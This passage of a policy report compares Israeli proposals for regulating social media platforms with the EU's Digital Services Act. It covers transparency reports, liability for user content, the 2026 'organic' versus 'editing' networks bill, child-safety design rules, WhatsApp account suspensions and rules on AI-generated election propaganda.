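According to ISOC-IL's summary, however, the report would cover moderation carried out after a government request but leave out requests that the platform refused. Readers therefore couldn't use it to calculate a compliance rate or see which kinds of request the platforms thought unjustified. The dispute over whether platforms judge the Cyber Unit's requests independently lacks this evidence.

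The plan may also leave users unaware that the government requested a removal. A platform would have to give the reason for a removal, but it could cite its own guidelines even when a prosecutor sent the report. The DSA is only somewhat better on this point. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Examining the reach of the EU's Digital Services Act* explains that a platform must tell the user when it acted on a third party's notice, including one from law enforcement, but must identify the sender only when this is strictly necessary. Adding a sentence to the Israeli bill that requires platforms to name a government requester, with an exception for live investigations, would do more for users than either text.

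The plan has no equivalent to the DSA's rules on wider risks, which began to apply in August 2023 to the first 19 services that the EU had designated as very large. According to Panoptykon's *Fixing recommender systems*, these services must assess and reduce "systemic risks" in their design, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. Independent auditors then examine their compliance, and researchers can request data.

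This difference matters because a platform can treat every complaint fairly while its recommendation system keeps promoting the same kind of post to millions of people. Notices and appeals would reveal little about that. Yearly reports might help, but the company would write them and nobody outside would have a right to check the underlying data. A report published in Hebrew might also include little about how the platform handles Hebrew content. In *Applied Brainstorming Outline*, a paper for the Tachlith Institute, Gil argued that transparency duties should improve understanding of how platforms' systems work in Israel, particularly in Hebrew. The largest platforms in the EU must report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Israel could ask for the same figures for Hebrew and Arabic.

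The other large difference between the plan and the Digital Services Act is in fines. Legislators wrote the penalties in existing consumer law with ordinary businesses in mind, and a global company might treat them as a minor expense unless the bill raised them. Consumer class actions might be a stronger deterrent. The EU also charges the largest platforms a yearly fee to pay for their supervision, whereas Israel's consumer authority would have to take on the new work alongside its existing duties.

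The plan's inclusion of WhatsApp, presented in 2022 as a difference from similar laws, is now less unusual. The DSA's rules for online platforms cover public channels but not private messaging, and in January 2026 the European Commission designated WhatsApp as a very large platform because of its Channels feature. The Israeli plan would still go further by including the whole messaging service.

### What enforcement in Europe has shown

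The European Commission supervises the largest platforms itself. It opens an investigation, sends the company preliminary findings and considers its reply. It can then accept binding promises from the company or find a breach and impose a fine.

The Commission issued the first fine on 5 December 2025, ordering X, formerly Twitter, to pay €120 million. It found that X's blue check marks misled users, because anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check. It also found that X's advertising archive was inadequate and that the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data. On the same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its advertising archive and did not fine the company.

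The X case had begun two years earlier, in December 2023, partly because of concern about illegal content on the service after Hamas's attack on Israel. The Commission was still investigating that question after it issued the fine. This gives some support to IDI's decision to center its plan on transparency, because a regulator can show that an archive lacks information much more easily than that a platform did too little about illegal posts. But two of the three breaches concerned archives and data access for outsiders, and the 2022 plan would require neither.

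In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly difficult to report illegal content, and that their appeal systems did not let users explain their case or supply evidence. Meta denied that it had broken the law. A right of appeal may do little for users who cannot present their case. The Israeli plan promises an appeal against any decision, but ISOC-IL's summary does not mention a right to submit evidence or to have a person review the case.

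More recent cases have focused even less on individual posts. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok, a chatbot that had produced sexualised images of real people. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing features such as endless scrolling and automatic play. Both cases are based on the DSA's rules about risk. An Israeli authority with only the powers in the 2022 plan could demand better notices from X or TikTok, but it would have no clear basis for either investigation.

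### Whether European protections reach Israelis

Israel would have less need for its own law if platforms gave all users the protections that the DSA gives Europeans. Many companies did this with the EU's privacy law of 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation, because one system for all users cost less than two. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's analysis predicted that platforms would not do the same with the DSA. Moderation depends on language, so moderating well in Hebrew means paying for people and software that understand it. Platforms had also kept their procedures under Germany's NetzDG separate from those for other countries. Laws also conflict between countries. India, for example, forbids platforms to tell users that its police have requested a removal.

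According to the same analysis, the public outside Europe would probably gain something from risk assessments and transparency reports, because the underlying services are much the same everywhere. But an assessment written for the EU can miss local dangers. The analysis gives the example of WhatsApp, which is a main source of news in parts of South Asia. Israel is in a similar position because much of its harmful content travels through WhatsApp and Telegram.

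Yasur and Ring examined the reports that ISOC-IL's helpline sent to platforms, and the replies it received, during the first two months of the war that began on 7 October 2023. The DSA had started to apply to the largest platforms shortly before the war. The helpline screens complaints from the public before passing them on. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all recognise it as a trusted flagger, so it should get better service than an ordinary Israeli user.

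In the first week the platforms responded quickly and well. After that, most replies were slow, and the helpline received almost no adequate response at weekends. The platforms did worst with false information and other content that needed human judgement. The study shows that the new EU law had not brought reliable service to a well-placed Israeli organisation, though ISOC-IL campaigns for regulation. The study did not measure how the platforms treated similar reports from Europe in the same weeks, so it cannot prove that Europeans fared better.

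The good first week suggests that the platforms could do better when they committed the staff. Yasur and Ring cite research by Internews, a media development organisation, that found the same pattern elsewhere. After the Russian invasion, Meta usually answered its trusted partners in Ukraine within 72 hours, while partners reporting on the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, waited weeks or months.

Meta announced that it had acted on 795,000 items in the three days after the attack, and TikTok that it had removed more than 775,000 videos by 25 October. These totals do not show how many reports users had made or how many harmful posts remained. Yasur and Ring also cite a January 2022 survey by ISOC-IL, in which the great majority of Israelis said they seldom or never used platforms' reporting tools, mainly because they did not know how or doubted that anyone took the reports seriously. The plan would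 address that doubt by requiring platforms to tell people what happened to their reports, though this would persuade few people if the answers still arrived weeks late.

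## Rival Israeli plans and the points in dispute

IDI's plan would give users explanations and appeals. When a stranger posts someone's intimate photographs, the victim mainly wants them taken down within hours, and one of the government's two committees began by considering such victims.

### The two committees of 2022

The Justice Ministry committee that Gideon Sa'ar set up argued in its October 2022 report that abuse does more damage online than offline. The abuser never sees the victim's reaction and can stay anonymous, strangers spread the post further, and copies can resurface years after the original has gone. A victim who reports the post may receive only an automatic thank-you message and have no way to check what happened next. Many services accept reports only from account holders, and much of their guidance is not in Hebrew.

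The committee argued for platform liability on the ground that platforms can stop the harm more easily than victims can. A platform can delete a post in moments, whereas a victim who wants to sue an anonymous author must first identify them through an expensive and uncertain process. The committee compared three models: full immunity for platforms, full liability, and a "safe harbour", which protects a platform until it learns of an illegal post and fails to act. It concluded that Israel should first create a procedure for notifying platforms of illegal content, which is the core of a safe harbour.

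The committee cited surveys by Bezeq, an Israeli telecommunications company, to show that the problem was growing. In 2018, 67% of respondents had come across online shaming, up from 58% in 2015. But shaming is often legal, so liability for illegal posts would cover only some of what these people saw.

The Communications Ministry committee reported in December 2022. Its members included Revital Swid, who had tried to narrow the 2018 Facebook bill. The committee wanted to create a dedicated regulator for platforms used by more than 5% of the population and require those platforms to remove illegal content promptly.

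The committee rejected the idea that a large platform is a neutral noticeboard. Platforms write the rules, decide who has broken them and choose which posts to promote, so the committee compared them to factories that must limit the pollution they cause. It also considered them close to "dual-nature" bodies, which are private organisations that Israeli courts hold to some of the duties of a public authority, such as acting fairly and proportionately. For this second comparison, it relied on rulings about the diamond exchange and a Jerusalem burial society.

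The committee's plan would fill two gaps in IDI's. It would have platforms report how many active users they have in Israel, and it devotes a chapter to adapting the EU's risk-management duty to the country.

Elad Gil of the Tachlith Institute also took a public-law approach, under which a platform owes its users published rules, reasons for its decisions and a hearing because of its power over public debate. Legislators would not have to decide whether someone who pays nothing is a "consumer", as they must under IDI's plan to use consumer law. But if courts treat platforms too much like the state, which cannot ban most rude or hateful speech, platforms might have to leave up abuse that they now delete.

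### The 2026 bill: organic and editing networks

Three members of the governing coalition, Michal Woldiger, Ohad Tal and Tsega Melaku, introduced a very different plan in February 2026. Their bill, *הצעת חוק אחריות במרחב הרשת, התשפ"ו–2026*, mainly addresses platforms' power to suppress speech and divides social networks into two kinds.

An "organic" network ranks posts only by how users engage with them, and paid promotion counts as engagement. It removes a post only when an Israeli court orders it to, though it may hide content from a user who asks not to see it. The sponsors compare such a network to a noticeboard. The network would not be liable for users' posts if it published its ranking rules, followed them and gave victims the information they needed to sue the author.

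An "editing" network removes posts under its own rules, limits their reach or promotes them for other reasons. The sponsors compare it to a newspaper, and it would bear full criminal and civil liability for everything its users post.

The bill would also create a civil wrong of "silencing", which a platform would commit if it:

- denied an Israeli access in breach of anti-discrimination law;
- restricted content under rules that were missing from the user agreement;
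- relied on an unfair term in that agreement;
- restricted content without allowing an appeal and answering its substance at least 24 hours beforehand.

A court would award the user NIS 50,000 for each act, without proof of damage. Only an Israeli court order would protect the platform, even if it thought the post was illegal.

The bill's best feature is that judges would not have to measure political bias. According to its explanatory notes, earlier bills would have applied anti-discrimination law to the treatment of different viewpoints, so judges would have had to sort posts by political camp and compare them. Under the 2026 bill, a judge would mostly decide whether the platform had published its rules, given notice and answered the appeal. IDI wants platforms to have much the same duties, and fixed compensation would give users a reason to enforce them.

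The bill works badly for urgent cases. Suppose someone reports the post discussed earlier, which urged readers to stab people at a bus station. Facebook removes content under its own rules, so the bill would treat it as an editing network. If it deleted the post at once, it would owe the author NIS 50,000, even if the Cyber Unit had asked for the removal. If it waited for an appeal, the post would spread and Facebook could be liable for it. Facebook could remove the post quickly without these risks only under a court order like those in the Facebook bill.

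An editing network could limit its liability by contacting the author within 24 hours of a complaint, waiting 48 hours for a reply and giving the victim the details needed to sue. But the bill and its notes contradict each other about the reply, so a platform could not know which to follow. The clause limits liability if the author does *not* send a satisfactory defence of the post, whereas the notes limit it if the author does.

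Facebook could become an organic network instead, but it would then need a court order to remove spam and bullying and would have to rank posts purely by engagement. Shwartz Altshuler and Wiener blame such ranking for the spread of emotive falsehoods, so the bill would give its strongest protection to a design that IDI considers part of the problem.

### Whether liability protects victims or suppresses lawful speech

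The Justice Ministry committee showed that victims often get no useful response from platforms, and ISOC-IL's wartime helpline had the same experience even as a trusted flagger. Liability would make it more expensive for platforms to ignore complaints. But in January 2022 Shwartz Altshuler and Wiener told the Knesset that a duty to remove false content would inevitably lead platforms to remove too much, and would give companies the state's job of deciding what is false.

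The 2026 bill also penalises wrongful removals, to discourage platforms from removing too much. That is a reasonable idea, but the bill gives platforms no sure way to avoid both penalties.

A safe harbour for intimate images would probably threaten much less lawful speech than one for defamation. A platform can act on an intimate image as soon as the person in it says that they did not consent, but to judge an accusation of corruption, it would have to know whether the accusation was true.

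A high number of removed posts could mean good protection or excessive deletion, so removal counts cannot settle the dispute. Independent reviewers would have to sample posts removed before and after a liability rule took effect and check how many were lawful. They would also need to know how long victims had waited for posts to be removed. No Israeli study has made that comparison.

### Who should enforce the duties

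IDI and ISOC-IL chose the existing consumer authority, which could begin work sooner than a new body. But the authority is part of the government and would need staff who understand recommendation systems. The Communications Ministry committee argued that technology changes too fast for an agency without specialists. It proposed a regulator that would work alongside those that supervise commercial broadcasting and would update the rules over time. This proposal makes sense technically, but a body that can keep revising the rules for public debate is also more attractive to a government that wants to control that debate.

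Woldiger and the other sponsors share this fear. They warn in their notes that a government could misuse the power they want to take from the platforms, and their bill leaves most enforcement to users' lawsuits. Yet it also puts the communications minister in charge of carrying it out. If a court found that a network had falsely called itself organic, the minister could fine it up to NIS 100,000 per Israeli user. For a network with one million Israeli users, the maximum would be NIS 100 billion. A minister who could choose any sum up to that figure would have enormous influence over the company.

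Lawsuits have their own limits. They come after the damage, and people with money or an organisation behind them are more likely to sue. Campaigners could also file thousands of NIS 50,000 claims over minor procedural errors.

Supreme Court Justice Noam Sohlberg enforced rules on political content during the 2026 election as chair of the Central Elections Committee, which runs Israel's elections. In July he ordered Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich to delete an AI-generated campaign video because it was too misleading, according to Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026). The video showed Gadi Eisenkot, Netanyahu's main rival, shaking hands with the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, as Йак reported in *Судья Сольберг запретил AI-видео партии Смотрича* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Sohlberg granted a Likud petition and ordered Eisenkot to remove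 a video with AI-generated soldiers, Ynet reported.

Two orders against opposing camps suggest some independence but are too few to prove it. They also concerned only a handful of campaigns, while a platform regulator would oversee millions of decisions. The rules on who appoints it, who can dismiss it and who controls its budget would matter more than which ministry it belonged to. None of the plans can allay the fear of political control until legislators write those rules.

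### Content or product design

IDI's plan of 2022 mostly concerned how platforms treat individual posts and users. By September 2026 Shwartz Altshuler was arguing that this was not enough. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Meta Agreed to Protect America's Children. Who Will Protect Israel’s?*, she wrote about a settlement between Meta and nearly every US state. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and change Facebook and Instagram for American users under 18. The changes include:

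- a default limit of two hours a day;
- restrictions on night-time access and on notifications during school hours;
- stronger age checks;
- hidden like counts;
- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised.

Shwartz Altshuler considered the changes more important than the money because they apply to the product whatever its users post. In Israel, arguments about online safety quickly become arguments about terrorism, incitement and political speech, and a rule on endless scrolling avoids most of those disputes. She wanted Israel to make platforms assess the risks to children, adopt safer default settings and show that their protections work in Hebrew and Arabic.

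She also acknowledged the settlement's weaknesses. No court ruled that addictive design is illegal, and about $5 billion of the payment depends on Meta's competitors making similar changes. A settlement also doesn't show that the changes will improve children's sleep or mental health.

Design rules can also limit access to information. Shwartz Altshuler described an Israeli child who opens Instagram after a missile siren to find out what happened and then cannot stop watching graphic clips. A night-time restriction might help that child sleep, but it could block urgent news during an attack. An optional feed without personalisation would be easier to defend, because it removes no posts and users can decide whether to turn it on.

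The 2026 Knesset bill also has design rules for children, which would require platforms to estimate users' ages, obtain a parent's consent and let parents monitor what their children see. Less sensibly, platforms would have to identify minors to every other user. The sponsors want adults to take more care around minors, but the label would also help predators find children.

The settlement could provide some of the missing evidence. Its changes cover only Americans, so researchers could compare American teenagers' app use before and after the changes with that of teenagers in other countries over the same period. Israel would be a poor comparison on its own because war affects both sleep and phone use. In a 2024 Justice Ministry report that Shwartz Altshuler cited, 63% of Israelis aged 12 to 17 said they had encountered difficult or harmful content about the war. That is a good reason to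 reduce children's exposure, but it does not show whether a content rule or a design rule would reduce it more.

### Whether a small market can make platforms comply

American states could offer Meta a settlement covering nearly all of its home market. Israel is a far smaller market, and apart from the Arabic-speaking countries, few of a platform's other large markets share either of its two main languages. The Justice Ministry committee noted that harmful content is most common where platforms lack automatic filters for a local language.

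Israelis depend heavily on WhatsApp, although the company has little local presence. About 99% of Israeli adults use it, according to ISOC-IL figures cited in Shwartz Altshuler's *What If WhatsApp Goes Dark on Election Day?*, which the Israel Democracy Institute published two days before the October 2026 election. Parties organise activists and transport on it, and the Central Elections Committee uses it to communicate with polling station secretaries.

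WhatsApp cannot ordinarily read private messages, so it looks for suspicious patterns, such as a quiet account that suddenly creates groups and sends hundreds of messages. Campaign workers do this on election day. Shwartz Altshuler warned that the system might block them by mistake, or that opponents might send coordinated false reports of terrorism or child abuse to get them banned. She added that voting might be over before WhatsApp restored the accounts, and asked whom anyone could call for help.

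The first danger also arose in practice. Dozens of Israelis lost their WhatsApp accounts in July 2026, and Meta acknowledged that its systems can suspend people by mistake, The Yeshiva World reported in *META Admits It “Sometimes Makes Mistakes” After Wave Of WhatsApp Account Suspensions*. Meta did not explain the suspensions or confirm a wider technical fault. ISOC-IL could only advise users to back up important information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel sees wave of WhatsApp account suspensions, raising user concerns*.

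IDI's 2022 plan would give these users a local representative and a right of appeal, which are useful for an ordinary suspension. But an appeal that takes a week would be too late for an account suspended on election day. Parties and the elections committee would need an emergency contact who could restore an account within minutes, and the law would have to set that deadline.

Meta complies with most of the Cyber Unit's requests, which suggests that the main obstacle for ordinary users is the company's priorities rather than its ability to work in Hebrew. Fines based on turnover might change those priorities, but a company might instead withdraw a feature from a small market. Publishing response times for Hebrew and Arabic alongside those for English would show whether a new law had any effect.

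### IDI's call to ban fabricated images of opponents

IDI resists broad bans on speech, but it asked for one in 2026. In January, Likud posted a fabricated picture of two opposition leaders, Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, with Arab party leaders who had just agreed to work together. The JC reported that neither man had attended the Arab leaders' meeting. Bennett's party filed a police complaint over "malicious forgery", according to *Bennett files complaint against Likud over fake image of him* (2026).

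The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda* called for a rule against election propaganda that uses any AI-generated material portraying political rivals. It argued that such material already counts as unfair interference under section 13 of the Election Propaganda Law. It said labels would not be enough because a general AI label does not show whether the people are fake or only the background.

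Four years earlier IDI had been more cautious. Zulat, an Israeli human rights group, had presented bills on false news to a Knesset committee on 3 January 2022, according to its *Fake News and Human Rights Violations*. UnHerd's *Freedom of speech is fundamental to a democracy… But…* reports that Zulat wanted the state to prosecute people who create or spread certain false information, arguing that this information harms minorities, elections and the public's right to know.

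Shwartz Altshuler, for IDI, and Wiener, for ISOC-IL, signed the letter opposing this approach. They argued that vague offences invite selective enforcement and that officials should not decide what is true. They preferred rules about form, such as exposing fake accounts and labelling political advertising. They also warned against turning the elections committee into a censor, since its chair has no means of checking facts during a campaign.

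The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear. The letter cited a 2016 guideline that prosecutors should use an existing offence mainly against falsehoods of form, such as a document made to look like another document. A fabricated picture that looks like a photograph is similar. The chair can ask whether the event took place without judging anyone's political argument. IDI's ban would also bind campaigns rather than ordinary users, and would not require platforms to remove anything.

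But the proposed ban is wider than this reasoning supports. "Any materials" would include an obvious cartoon of a rival if a party made it with AI, although the same cartoon drawn by hand would be legal. In Shwartz Altshuler (2021), IDI had recommended that the chair be able to restrain propaganda that breaks other laws only in exceptional cases that severely harm free and fair elections. The procedure also conflicts with IDI's stance on the Facebook bill. IDI insisted that the Knesset define in law the speech forbidden under that bill, but it wanted officials to read the new AI ban into a general clause because legislation seemed unlikely.

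Sohlberg adopted a narrower rule. From 26 July 2026, campaigns had to label new material that they had created or substantially altered digitally in a way that could mislead the public, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES*. The Jerusalem Post's editorial *Israel must enforce its new election rules for the age of AI* supported the labels and called for faster rulings and real penalties. It argued that the rules should target deception and leave satire legal. A ban on realistic fabrications that campaigns present as real would fit IDI's earlier principles better than the ban IDI proposed.

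The Straits Times reported in *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026) that AI-generated attacks were still common days before the vote, despite the labels. On election day, the monitoring group FakeReporter found AI-generated images, false reports of fraud at polling stations and suspected Iranian interference, according to Ynet.

IDI's ban would not have prevented much of this either. People can spread false reports of fraud without AI, and foreign operatives have little reason to obey Israeli election law. Even one of Shwartz Altshuler's own examples falls outside the ban, because it does not depict anyone's political rival. In *Israel’s first AI-era elections will put democracy to the test*, she imagined a fake video of the elections committee's chair announcing that the vote had been postponed, which could keep many people at home.
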